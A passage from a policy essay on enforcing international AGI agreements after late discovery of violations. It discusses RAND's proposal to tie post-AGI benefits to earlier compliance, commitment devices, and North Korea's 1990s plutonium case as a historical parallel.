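RAND proposes tying what states receive after AGI to how they behaved before it. States that kept the agreement might get a larger share of the economic benefits, access to the new technology or security guarantees, and proven cheaters might be excluded. RAND recommends developing such arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. In principle, this would make late discovery valuable again, since a violation found after AGI arrived could still affect what the violator receives.

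Whether the threat of punishment is credible depends on who holds power afterwards. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whoever reaches AGI first dominates everyone else in every domain, so nobody can punish the winner. If the penalty after AGI is 100 and discovery is 90 percent likely, the expected penalty is 90 when cheating has no chance of producing such dominance. A 50 percent chance of dominance cuts the expected penalty to 45 and also gives the cheater more reason to take the risk.

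The threat is more believable if the cheater still needs other countries after AGI arrives. It might depend on them for chips, factory equipment, minerals or customers, and they could refuse to trade with it. They would also have to keep refusing when the cheater, by then the most advanced country, offered them a profitable deal.

A leader could also promise to share the benefits of AGI with rivals that held back, but it would have less reason to keep its word once it no longer feared them. The parties could make the promise firmer by giving up control in advance. For example, they could place assets with a third country, give each other ownership stakes in AI companies, or divide control of essential equipment so that no one could operate it alone. A dominant state might still seize what it had given away, but it would have to openly break an existing arrangement, not just fail to keep a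 promise.

These measures are therefore most useful against a state that expects a limited lead. They do little to deter a state that expects to dominate everyone, and ordinary penalties are also least able to stop such a state.

### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

In 1992, inspectors discovered a nuclear violation in North Korea after the plutonium already existed. The country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect that April. In May, North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

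Inspectors took samples at North Korea's reprocessing plant. Separated plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991, so it had probably made more than it admitted. American intelligence estimated that it might have enough for one or two bombs. The discovery came one to three years after the plutonium was separated.

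In February 1993, the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from this work. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. In the spring of 1994, it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past production. The United States considered sanctions and an attack on the site before the two countries reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994.

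Under the deal, North Korea stopped its working reactor and its reprocessing plant, and halted construction of two much larger reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. It did not have to account to the agency for the missing plutonium until it was due to receive the main nuclear parts for the new reactors, and the deal never reached that stage.

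The freeze lasted about eight years. The working reactor could make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, so the freeze kept North Korea from making nearly 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made well over 200 kg a year. The discovery also strengthened the case for wider inspections everywhere, which led to the additional protocol of 1997.

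But the deal did not end the weapons program. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty the next month. It then extracted plutonium from the 8,000 rods, which the deal had kept in storage inside the country, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Late discovery therefore limited the growth of North Korea's arsenal for most of a decade without recovering the original plutonium. This worked because further production depended on a few large facilities that inspectors could watch. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly accept that they cannot recover the weights and focus on the violator's chips. However, the time gained before discovery would be worth more to an AI developer, because North Korea's hidden plutonium was enough for only one or two bombs,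 while a hidden model can run on every chip its owner obtains later.

The case is less encouraging for deterrence. North Korea violated its obligations, then received fuel oil and a promise of two reactors in exchange for stopping. The bargain was probably better than an unrestricted program or a war, but another government could conclude that the consequences of getting caught late are tolerable. A settlement that limits the damage from one violation can make the next one more attractive, unless the violator also has to give up something it values.
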